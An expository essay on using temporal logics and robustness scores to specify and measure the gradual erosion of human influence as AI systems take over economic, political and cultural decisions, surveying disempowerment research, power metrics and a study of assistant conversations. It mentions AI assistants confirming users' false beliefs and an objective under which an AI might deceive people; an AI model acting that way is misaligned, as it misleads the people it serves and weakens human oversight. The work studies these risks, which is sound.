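# Quantitative temporal logics for the gradual and cumulative erosion of human influence

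## Gradual loss of human influence and what yes-or-no specifications miss

A temporal logic is a formal language for stating requirements on how a system behaves over time, for example that a lift never moves with its doors open or that every request eventually gets an answer. Engineers use these logics to check hardware, software and controllers. In classical temporal logics, each history of the system either satisfies a requirement or violates it. Quantitative temporal logics instead assign each history a number, such as the margin by which it stays clear of a limit or an average over the whole history. The difference matters most for harms that build up in small amounts. One such harm may be the gradual loss of human influence over economies, governments and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and decisions that now fall to people.

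### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this worry. It argues that large social systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people in order to run. This dependence explains much of why the systems serve people, but it goes unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI supplies the labour and the thinking more cheaply, the systems will stop depending on people, and people will lose much of their power to steer them.

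Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, so people, as earners and shoppers, decide most of what gets made. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose ground to one that lets AI systems decide faster. As wages shrink, so does the share of production that depends on what people want. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and human police officers can refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need of their citizens' taxes and are already less responsive to them. In culture, ideas have so far needed human minds to carry them, which limited the damage they could do, because an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

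Kulveit and colleagues think that a loss of human influence in one of these systems can spread to the others as easily as the others can check it. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This makes up for the lost wages, but it moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens now depend on the state for income, while the state no longer depends on their taxes, so the old link between taxation and representation weakens.

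In this scenario, people lose control gradually rather than on a particular day. A company automates its purchasing. A ministry starts to draft bills with an AI system. Someone takes the system's advice and comes back for more (in the model of *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), reliance grows with use). Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, but together the steps could be ruinous, even without a great leap in AI capability or an AI system scheming for power. The usual warning signs may also be missing, because output could grow quickly while people lose their say in what it is for. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power has moved to automated optimization processes. The statement "citizens can vote" would then remain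 true throughout.

Official definitions of loss of control fit gradual disempowerment badly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the International AI Safety Report refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Both definitions concern a system that its operators no longer control, but in gradual disempowerment every system may keep doing what its operator asks. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the thesis to armed forces. They expect mitigation to be difficult for a similar reason, because small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until the authority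 has already gone. They add that the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines the phenomenon.

### Is it plausible?

Some people who take AI risk seriously doubt that this would disempower everyone. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that wages may vanish but argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn, governments can tax them. Wealth would be badly concentrated, but some humans would still be in charge. If researchers have solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), the few dozen people who lead the top states and AI companies could also ask truthful, superhumanly capable AI advisers whether they were about to lose everything. So the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power.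 Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also expects people to have time to react, since slow problems become visible early.

The reply is that ownership and office may be worth little once nobody needs the owner. Property rights hold because a state enforces them, and tax revenue reaches people because a state passes it on, so these safeguards rely on an institution that is becoming less dependent on its citizens. A title doesn't guarantee power either. The British tax authority still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the King has almost no say in how it is spent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal argument in the same direction: the gains from trade with humans go to zero as AI stops depending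 on them, and human leverage suffices only while that dependence and the AI's losses from conflict together exceed the share humans need. The paper allows an exception for laws that still bind after human leverage is gone. These arguments explain how owners could lose control, but they are weaker evidence that owners would lose it, given good advice and only a few parties to coordinate, and Davidson's odds may well be right.

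*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different objection, that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. The scenario hardly includes organised resistance or social conflict, either of which could make events branch, reverse or jump. This gives anyone writing a requirement a reason to expect histories with recoveries and sudden breaks as well as smooth declines. If Davidson is right that people can respond as problems emerge, somebody must first be able to tell a bad history from a harmless one.

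### Why a specification has to mention influence

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, which require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, including the uncertainties. A safety specification states, in the vocabulary of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails. The guarantee covers only what the specification contains. If the specification forbids injuries and blackouts but has no term for human influence, a system can provably meet it while people lose influence. Such a term is hard to write because "losing influence" is hardly more precise than "harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues call a vague predicate, with borderline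 cases that people dispute. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that even extensive discussions of losing control often do not first establish what control is. They also deny that control is binary, since people can lose it at one level and keep it at another, and one group can have it while another does not.

### Traces and temporal operators

Let h(t) be how much influence people have at step t, from 0 (none) to 1 (full influence), where a step might be a month or a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar scale for human agency and warns that a low value describes only the state being assessed. A single value cannot establish permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Measuring h(t) is a separate problem, for which Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators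 such as the AI share of GDP. For now, we assume its value is known.

A trace is one complete history of the system: h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, treat a computation as an infinite sequence of states, and infinite traces suit this subject because they leave room for losses that never end. A state predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a single moment, such as h ≥ 0.5. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, builds requirements on whole traces out of state predicates, the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, if-then) and a handful of temporal operators:

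- X, "next". X(h ≥ 0.5) holds at a step if h is at least 0.5 one step later.
- G, "always". G(h ≥ 0.35) holds if h is at least 0.35 now and at every later step.
- F, "eventually". F(h < 0.5) holds if h is below 0.5 now or at some later step.
- U, "until". (h ≥ 0.8) U (h ≤ 0.4) holds if h is at some point 0.4 or less, and is 0.8 or more at every step before that. Influence goes from high to low without passing through the middle.

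A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Operators can be nested. For example, F G(h ≥ 0.5) requires h to stay at or above 0.5 from some step onwards, so a trace can satisfy it despite any number of lapses, as long as they eventually stop.

The literature on gradual disempowerment does not use this notation, so the formulas about h are illustrations. The four histories below are invented examples.

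| History | Influence h(t) | Lowest value | Largest loss in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady path | 0.9 at every step | 0.9 | 0 |
| Slow decline | 0.9 − 0.005t up to step 100, then 0.4 for ever | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Short dip | 0.9, except 0.3 at steps 50 and 51 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sudden drop | 0.9 up to step 49, then 0.4 for ever | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the slow decline, people permanently lose more than half of their initial influence. In the short dip, they lose even more, but only for two steps, and then recover all of it, as might happen under an emergency government that hands back its powers.

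### Two requirements that the slow decline meets

A floor on influence is the obvious requirement, but it can accept a permanent loss and reject a temporary one. For example, G(h ≥ 0.35) means "influence is always at least 0.35". The slow decline satisfies this formula because influence never falls below 0.4, even though more than half of it is permanently lost. The short dip violates it because influence reaches 0.3 at step 50, although it later recovers fully.

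A natural repair to try is requiring that h never lose more than 0.01 in a single step. The sudden drop and the short dip violate this requirement, but the slow decline satisfies it because h loses only 0.005 per step. The requirement compares two successive values, which a predicate about one moment cannot do, but LTL can still express it when h takes finitely many values. Every value in the table is a multiple of 0.005, which gives 201 possible levels between 0 and 1. For each level c, the requirement includes the clause G(h = c → X(h ≥ c − 0.01)), meaning that whenever h equals c, the next value is at least c − 0.01.

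Combining the floor with the speed limit does not help either, because the slow decline satisfies both. Together they would even allow influence to fall from 0.9 to 0.35 in 55 steps. Kulveit and colleagues' point about many smaller shifts rests on the same arithmetic, since limiting the size of each step does not usefully limit the sum.

### How far the complaint goes

A yes-or-no LTL formula can detect gradual loss if its constants are better chosen. If the floor is raised to 0.5, the slow decline violates G(h ≥ 0.5) at step 81, when h reaches 0.495. But the verdict records only the crossing. The short dip and the sudden drop also violate the formula, both at step 50. Two steps later the short dip is back at 0.9, while the sudden drop stays at 0.4 permanently. The slow decline takes a hundred steps to reach 0.4. All three histories receive the same "no", which doesn't show how long influence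 stayed low or how fast it fell.

Cleverer formulas recover some of this.

| Formula | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(h ≥ 0.35) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Loss of at most 0.01 per step | yes | yes | no | no |
| G(h ≥ 0.5) | yes | no | no | no |
| F G(h ≥ 0.5) | yes | no | yes | no |
| (h ≥ 0.8) U (h ≤ 0.4) | no | no | yes | yes |

The formula F G(h ≥ 0.5) separates the histories that recover from those that do not, and most people would probably agree with that sorting. The "until" formula picks out the two abrupt falls. LTL can also limit duration. A chain of "next" operators can forbid h from staying below 0.5 for three steps in a row, a condition that the short dip satisfies and the two lasting losses violate.

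Each formula still returns only yes or no, though, and depends on constants fixed in advance. The formula F G(h ≥ 0.5) accepts a history with h at 0.1 for a million steps if influence recovers afterwards. It also accepts a decline that settles at 0.5 but rejects one that settles at 0.495. A limit of 0.05 on the loss over any 20 steps would rule out the slow decline, which loses 0.1 in that time, but a decline half as fast would satisfy it. Adding more formulas would distinguish more histories but still wouldn't measure how bad each one is.

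### Current values and accumulated values

LTL also cannot express some requirements, whatever constants are chosen. Ordinary temporal logic is enough for conditions on the current value of a numeric variable, because a variable with a bounded range can be replaced by yes-or-no variables that spell out its value in binary. Eight of them are enough for the 201 levels of h, and h ≥ 0.35 becomes a statement about those eight. LTL cannot, however, express conditions on a value that accumulates from the start of the trace, such as the requirement that the average of h so far never fall below 0.5. According to Boker and colleagues, this sort of accumulation yields languages that are no longer omega-regular.

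A requirement's language is the set of all traces that meet it. The language is omega-regular if a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise it. The machine reads an infinite trace step by step, and accepts or rejects it according to which states it visits infinitely often. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular language, so LTL cannot express a requirement whose language is not omega-regular.

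A simple case shows why no finite-state machine can check a lower bound on a running average. Let h be either 1 or 0 at each step, and require that the average so far never drop below one half. After n steps at 1, h can stay at 0 for n steps, but one more breaks the requirement, so the machine has to keep track of n. Since n can be any number and the machine has only finitely many states, there are numbers m < n such that m ones and n ones leave it in the same state. If both traces then continue with n zeros followed by ones for ever, the machine must accept both or reject both. But the trace that began with n ones meets the requirement, while the trace that began with m ones breaks it during the zeros. Boker and colleagues give the general reason, which is that the accumulated value has no bound, so a machine can't sort the possible pasts into finitely many classes and track only the class.

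A finite machine can check a fixed budget for total loss because the total it must track is bounded. At each step, the machine adds how far h lies below 0.9, and it rejects the trace once the total exceeds 10. The total grows in units of 0.005 and never shrinks, so the machine needs 2,001 states for the count and one more for "over budget". The short dip uses 1.2 of the budget. The slow decline exceeds the budget at step 63, and the sudden drop exceeds it at step 70. An average over the whole past is harder to check because good stretches offset later bad ones, and the surplus they build up can grow without limit. Expressing such an average requires a logic with built-in running sums or averages, though its verdicts may still be only yes or no.

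## Representing human influence as a number that changes over time

To apply the formulas above, we need a way to compute h(t). One way is to build a model of the world and work out what people could bring about if they tried. The other is to record what people and AI systems do, for example how many of a large company's purchasing decisions people still make. The first method comes closer to measuring what "influence" means, but nobody has a good enough model of a whole society. Recording behavior requires only data, but it is often unclear whether the data track influence at all.

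### Empowerment and POWER

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's influence by its *empowerment*, the channel capacity between its actions and the states that follow. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing the action gives about the resulting state, and channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can reach. A person has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment if their choice settles which of four outcomes occurs, and zero bits if it makes no difference.

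Turner and colleagues' POWER comes from work on why AI systems might seek power. It measures how well an agent could do at whatever it might turn out to want, by averaging over many reward functions, each of which gives every state a number for how desirable it is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − λ)/λ) × the average over R of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, R) is the most reward an ideal agent starting in state s could expect to collect under reward function R. The discount factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step it lies in the future. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

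Both measures assume that the user makes perfect use of every option. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI system that hands you a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell you what the buttons do. Your empowerment and POWER would be enormous, even though you would be about as helpless as before. Empowerment is also hard to compute. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), channel capacity is generally intractable when the dynamics are nonlinear, so that paper uses a linear approximation and treats everyone else's actions as noise.

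### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that allows for human error. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, rebuilt it from axioms. They designed it as an objective for AI systems to pursue, but one can also read it as a gauge. A goal, in their sense, is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The 2026 version has four stages:

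1. *Capability.* For each goal, C is 1 if the world is already in one of the goal's states, and 0 if the process has ended anywhere else. Otherwise C is λ times the expected value of C at the next step. With λ = 0.99, a goal that the person will certainly reach in ten steps scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The expectation comes from a model of how the person, other people and the AI system behave, mistakes included.
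2. *Individual power.* I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses (four possible outcomes, each with probability one half) is worth 0 bits.
3. *Everyone's power at one moment.* P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over people. The larger ξ is, the more P depends on those with the least power.
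4. *Long-term power.* L = −log₂ E[(Σ λ^u 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ], where u counts the steps from now, λ may differ from the one in stage 1, and E averages over possible futures. The parameter η penalises power that is uneven over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty.

P is the natural candidate for h(t), because L already summarizes the whole future in one number, which is what the temporal formula is meant to do. L could also serve as a signal. Heitzig and Potham mention forbidding an AI system to let L drop below its starting value, but they warn that there may be no available policy that satisfies this constraint.

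Under one of the axioms, if a person's life splits into two independent parts, their power in the whole should be the sum of their power in the parts. This forces the logarithm in stage 2, which the 2025 paper had called a somewhat arbitrary choice. The 2025 version also assumes that people plan for the worst action the AI system has not ruled out, which gives the system a reason to make binding promises. Heitzig and Potham tested that version in a small gridworld with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and discount factors of 0.99. A locked door separated a simulated human from most of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go.

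An invented example shows how the three measures differ. The residents of a town vote to choose one of four plans for a piece of land, and an AI system runs the planning office. The residents count as one person, each plan counts as one goal, and I is calculated without discounting. For POWER, the rewards of the plans are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

| What the planning office does | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | I with ζ = 2 (bits) |
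|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the vote | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Follows the vote 70% of the time, otherwise picks another plan at random | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Always carries out the same plan | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Picks a plan at random | 0 | 0.50 | −2 |

In the second row, each plan has a capability of 0.7, so I = log₂(4 × 0.49) ≈ 0.97. POWER never drops below 0.5, because an average plan is worth 0.5 even to residents with no say. Anyone using POWER for h(t) would first have to subtract that 0.5.

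The residents have no say in either of the last two rows, yet I is two bits lower when the office draws lots. If an AI system replaced the lottery with a fixed plan of its own, I would rise from −2 to 0 without anybody gaining influence. It's a mistake to read that rise as a gain in influence, though rewarding it as part of an objective is defensible, since people can at least plan around a fixed outcome.

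There is also more than one way to convert bits to a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by the 2 bits of full control and counting negative values as zero gives h = 0.49 in the second row, while mapping the whole range from −2 to 2 onto the scale gives 0.74. When the scale changes, a floor can be converted to its new value, but an average over time can't be converted in the same way.

Allowing for human error matters most when there are many options. Suppose a person picks the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β measures how reliably they choose. Heitzig and Potham show that I is highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the peak is at 19 options, where I is 2.4 bits. With 100 options, the person picks the one they want only 17 per cent of the time, and I falls to 1.5 bits. Empowerment would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, because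 it increases with the number of options and doesn't account for mistaken choices.

### What the power metric leaves out

The metric counts a capability the same way whether or not it depends on an AI system. Suppose someone could once attain four goals unaided, and can now attain eight with an AI system's help but only two without it. Their measured power has risen from 2 bits to 3, while their unaided power has dropped from 2 bits to 1. The gradual disempowerment thesis is about this kind of dependence, but the metric would count it as a gain until the help stopped. Heitzig and Potham suggest building into the world model a small chance that the AI system breaks down or turns against people, which would lower the value of capabilities that depend on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* avoids the problem by instead counting what the person can still secure by their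 own choices.

The metric also depends on which goals are listed. A customer who can choose among sixteen kinds of coffee has 4 bits, while a citizen whose vote alone decides whether the country goes to war has 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variants than others, which can distort the result. The distortion could be severe here, because a prosperous automated economy might keep adding consumer choices as political ones disappear. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that an AI system pursuing their objective might give people false beliefs about one another when this helps those people attain their goals, so a deceived population can score well.

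### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

None of this can be calculated for a real country, so people who want to track disempowerment look for proxies. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for each large social system:

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI share of GDP, counted apart from labour and capital; fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; scale of unsupervised AI spending |
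| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people; number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; role of AI in courts, policymaking and security; how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

Most of these indicators record who does the work, which is easier to observe than who decides what the work is for. The last political indicator is the closest to influence and the hardest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. For political influence, no year has a known exact value, such as 0.9, to compare other years against.

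An indicator can also rise or fall depending on whether it measures an amount or a share. Suppose people direct 60 of the 100 units an economy produces, and later 90 out of 900. The amount they direct has grown by half, but their share has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. A signal based on shares would show relative disempowerment, which a signal based on living standards would miss, but its value would be the same whether people were rich or starving.

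### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest direct study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the study mainly measured the *potential* for these distortions. A user who keeps asking the assistant what to say to a partner, and sends the answers word for word, shows potential for distorted action even if the messages happen to express what the user feels.

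One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. The screening step kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that showed a moderate or severe problem.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Typically the assistant confirmed what the user already believed, for instance that a conspiracy was watching them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development. The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret over a message sent. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per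 cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the assistant.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics doesn't fully explain the rise. But the evidence for an increase is suggestive at best, because users who leave ratings are an unusual group and the group may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes become rarer and everything else makes up a larger share of the ratings.

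These rates would make a poor h(t) without further work. One minus the severe rate is 0.99924, and a tenfold rise in severe cases would lower it only to 0.9924. Even in a single step, that drop would stay within the earlier limit of 0.01 on losses per step. The study also covers only one assistant and treats each conversation in isolation, so it can't show a person's reliance growing over months. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that longitudinal studies or methods akin to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. Either approach would need a different kind of data.

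The study's definition also covers something narrower than influence over society, since a prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values counts as empowered. This kind of empowerment can still be connected to influence over society. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI systems alone. If the humans in those teams mostly pass on the AI's suggestions, important work could drift away from human values while employment figures look fine.

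### Using AI is not the same as losing influence

Most of the sector indicators count how much AI does, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all of their code have not necessarily lost anything important. A discussion below the post compares AI to a musical instrument, which lets people make music they could never produce with their voices. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about lost skills, noting that someone who forgets how to steer by the stars but owns a satellite navigation device is no worse at getting where they want to go. Chin and colleagues argue that people might even keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

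The objection seems right, though limited. It means one minus the AI share of anything is a bad definition of h(t), because human influence can be higher or lower at the same share. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence:

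- *Interviews and self-reports.* Researchers can ask people whether they feel in charge. The conversation data give a reason for caution, though. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than of conversations in general, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them.
- *Prediction.* People who can foresee what a system will do have more of a hold on it. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more influence over the picture than one who types prompts and picks the best result.
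- *Planted errors.* An auditor slips in AI decisions that a human overseer ought to reject, and counts how many get through. An overseer who approves everything is only a rubber stamp.

Planted errors look like the most useful of these, because they test whether a human could have changed the outcome. A commenter on the post points out that they mostly catch failures that are easy to anticipate, and miss institutional reasons for oversight failing. Staff may notice an error but keep quiet for fear of liability, or the organisation may respond too slowly. The test could therefore track whether the organisation reverses each faulty decision. If overseers flag 90 of 100 planted errors but the organisation reverses only 45 of the decisions, 0.45 is a better estimate of the overseers' influence than 0.9.

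### Combining people and sectors

A single h(t) for humanity also has to account for how influence is distributed among people, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* leaves open in its own agency score. Distribution would matter even if every AI system helped its user. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant could keep booking scarce meeting rooms, leaving fewer for colleagues. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in small gridworlds to increase one person's empowerment, and measured the effect on a bystander's. They measured empowerment as the mutual information between actions and later states, without maximising it over ways of acting, and compared the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same world. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions. More capable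 assistants did not always do more damage, and the damage depended heavily on the assistant's objective.

Suppose everybody starts with an influence of 0.9, and one group keeps it while another falls to 0.1. The mean and the minimum are the simplest summaries, and Heitzig and Potham's P is a compromise between them. If ξ is 1 and h is proportional to Σ C^ζ, the sum inside the logarithm of I, then P ranks populations of equal size by the harmonic mean of h, which is one divided by the average of 1/h.

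| Share of people who fall to 0.1 | Mean | Minimum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.83 |

All three cases satisfy a floor of 0.35 on the mean, even the one in which half the population has lost nearly everything. None satisfies the same floor on the minimum, and one person in the world falling to 0.1 would be enough to violate it. With the harmonic mean, only the first case, the even split, falls below the floor. Rejecting only that case is at least a recognisable moral position, but the result depends on the scale of h. If h is instead a share of 2 bits of power, the harmonic mean for the even split is 0.39, which satisfies the floor.

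P gives the powerless only limited protection. With ξ = 1, taking somebody's last bit of choice outweighs any gain to one other person who started with 1 bit. But gains to two such people outweigh the loss if both end up with more than 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in general, the protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others, so a society of millions would need ξ above 20. P also falls as the population grows. A thousand people with equal power score about 10 bits less than one of them alone would. The harmonic mean avoids this because it divides by the number of people.

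None of these summaries shows which people have little influence. Imagine two equal groups that swap places every 50 steps, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, as parties in a democracy might. In a second history, one group stays at 0.9 and the other at 0.1 permanently. The mean, the minimum and the harmonic mean are the same at every step in both histories. Averaging over time first and then across groups would distinguish the two histories. Each group in the first history averages 0.5, so the harmonic mean is 0.5 there and 0.18 in the second. Heitzig and Potham consider this order as an alternative but prefer to combine people first, partly because that measures everyone's power at each moment.

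A vector of signals, h₁(t), h₂(t) and so on, keeps the information without fixing the order in advance. The formula G(h₁ ≥ 0.5 and h₂ ≥ 0.5) requires both groups' signals to stay at or above 0.5 at all times. The formula G F(h₁ ≥ 0.5) and G F(h₂ ≥ 0.5) requires only that neither signal stay below 0.5 forever. The alternating history satisfies the second formula, while the permanent exclusion violates it. No formula about a single combined signal can distinguish these two histories if the signal is the same in both.

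Sectors also need separate signals because what matters is whether people could still use their influence in one sector to recover it in another, and the mean, minimum and harmonic mean do not record this. Take the earlier case of a state that pays an income to citizens who have lost their wages, and suppose that their economic influence rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while their political influence falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The mean stays at 0.6, but the minimum rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the harmonic mean from 0.53 to 0.6. The last two rise because they penalize inequality. That makes sense between people, because each person has a claim to some influence, but a sector has no such claim.

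## Signal temporal logic: how far influence stays from a threshold

Once h(t) is a number, a requirement on it can also return a number. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on measured quantities such as speed, voltage or blood glucose. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL with yes-or-no verdicts. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) developed a numerical measure, called robustness, for a close relative of STL, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) did so for STL itself. Robustness is the signed margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula. The formulas about h are again illustrations.

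### Syntax

The smallest STL formula is a predicate μ ≥ c, which compares some function μ of the signal with a constant c. Larger formulas use "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and a version of "until" with a time limit:

φ ::= μ ≥ c | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

We measure the interval I in steps from the present and write it as a subscript, so φ₁ U₀₋₁₀ φ₂ holds if φ₂ holds at some step within the next ten and φ₁ holds at every step before that. F_I φ ("at some step in I") abbreviates true U_I φ, and G_I φ ("at every step in I") abbreviates ¬F_I ¬φ. For example, G₀₋₈₀ F₀₋₂₀ (h ≥ 0.6) means that whenever influence falls below 0.6 during the first 80 steps, it returns to at least 0.6 within 20 steps.

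### Robustness

The robustness ρ(φ, t) of a formula φ at step t follows the structure of the formula. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, give the rules for signals that advance in steps:

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| μ ≥ c | μ(t) − c |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ U_I φ₂ | for each step t′ in I, take the smallest of ρ(φ₂, t′) and all the values of ρ(φ₁) from t up to the step before t′; then take the largest result |

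So "or" takes the larger of two values, F_I takes the maximum over the interval, and G_I takes the minimum. To evaluate G₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≥ 0.35) on the short dip, we subtract 0.35 from each value of h. The margin is 0.55 at 99 of the 101 steps and −0.05 at steps 50 and 51, so the formula's value is the minimum, −0.05.

| Formula | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
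| G₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≥ 0.35) | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| G₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≥ 0.5) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| (h ≥ 0.8) U₀₋₁₀₀ (h ≤ 0.4) | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| G₀₋₈₀ F₀₋₂₀ (h ≥ 0.6) | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The "until" row describes an abrupt collapse. For the short dip, the best choice of t′ is step 50, where h is 0.1 below the upper limit of 0.4 and all earlier values are 0.1 above the lower limit of 0.8. For the slow decline, the best choice is about step 60, when h has already fallen 0.2 below the 0.8 limit but is still 0.2 above the 0.4 limit.

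### Soundness

By the soundness theorem, a trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. The proof starts with predicates and works up to larger formulas. The margin of a predicate is positive only if the predicate is true. "And" takes the minimum, which is positive only if all its members are, and "or" takes the maximum, which is positive only if at least one member is. Negation flips both the sign and the verdict.

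A robustness of 0 does not determine whether the formula is satisfied. The sudden drop satisfies the "until" formula because influence falls to exactly 0.4. If the formula used h < 0.4 instead, the sudden drop would violate it, but the robustness would still be 0.

Fainekos and Pappas prove a stronger result that makes the size of the number meaningful too. If a trace has robustness r, every other trace that differs from it by less than |r| at every step receives the same verdict. The slow decline meets the floor of 0.35 with a margin of 0.05, so a measurement error below 0.05 would not change the verdict. That margin is small, since sampling error alone leaves the true rate of reversal uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction in the earlier audit with 100 planted errors.

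### Why the two permanent losses tie

For a floor, robustness is the lowest value of h minus the floor. Raising the floor from 0.35 to 0.5 lowers every history's score by 0.15 and leaves their order unchanged. The slow decline and the sudden drop tie because both have a minimum of 0.4, and the short dip comes last because it falls to 0.3. The score doesn't depend on how long influence stays low or whether it recovers, so with the floor at 0.35, a permanent drop to 0.3 would score −0.05, the same as the short dip.

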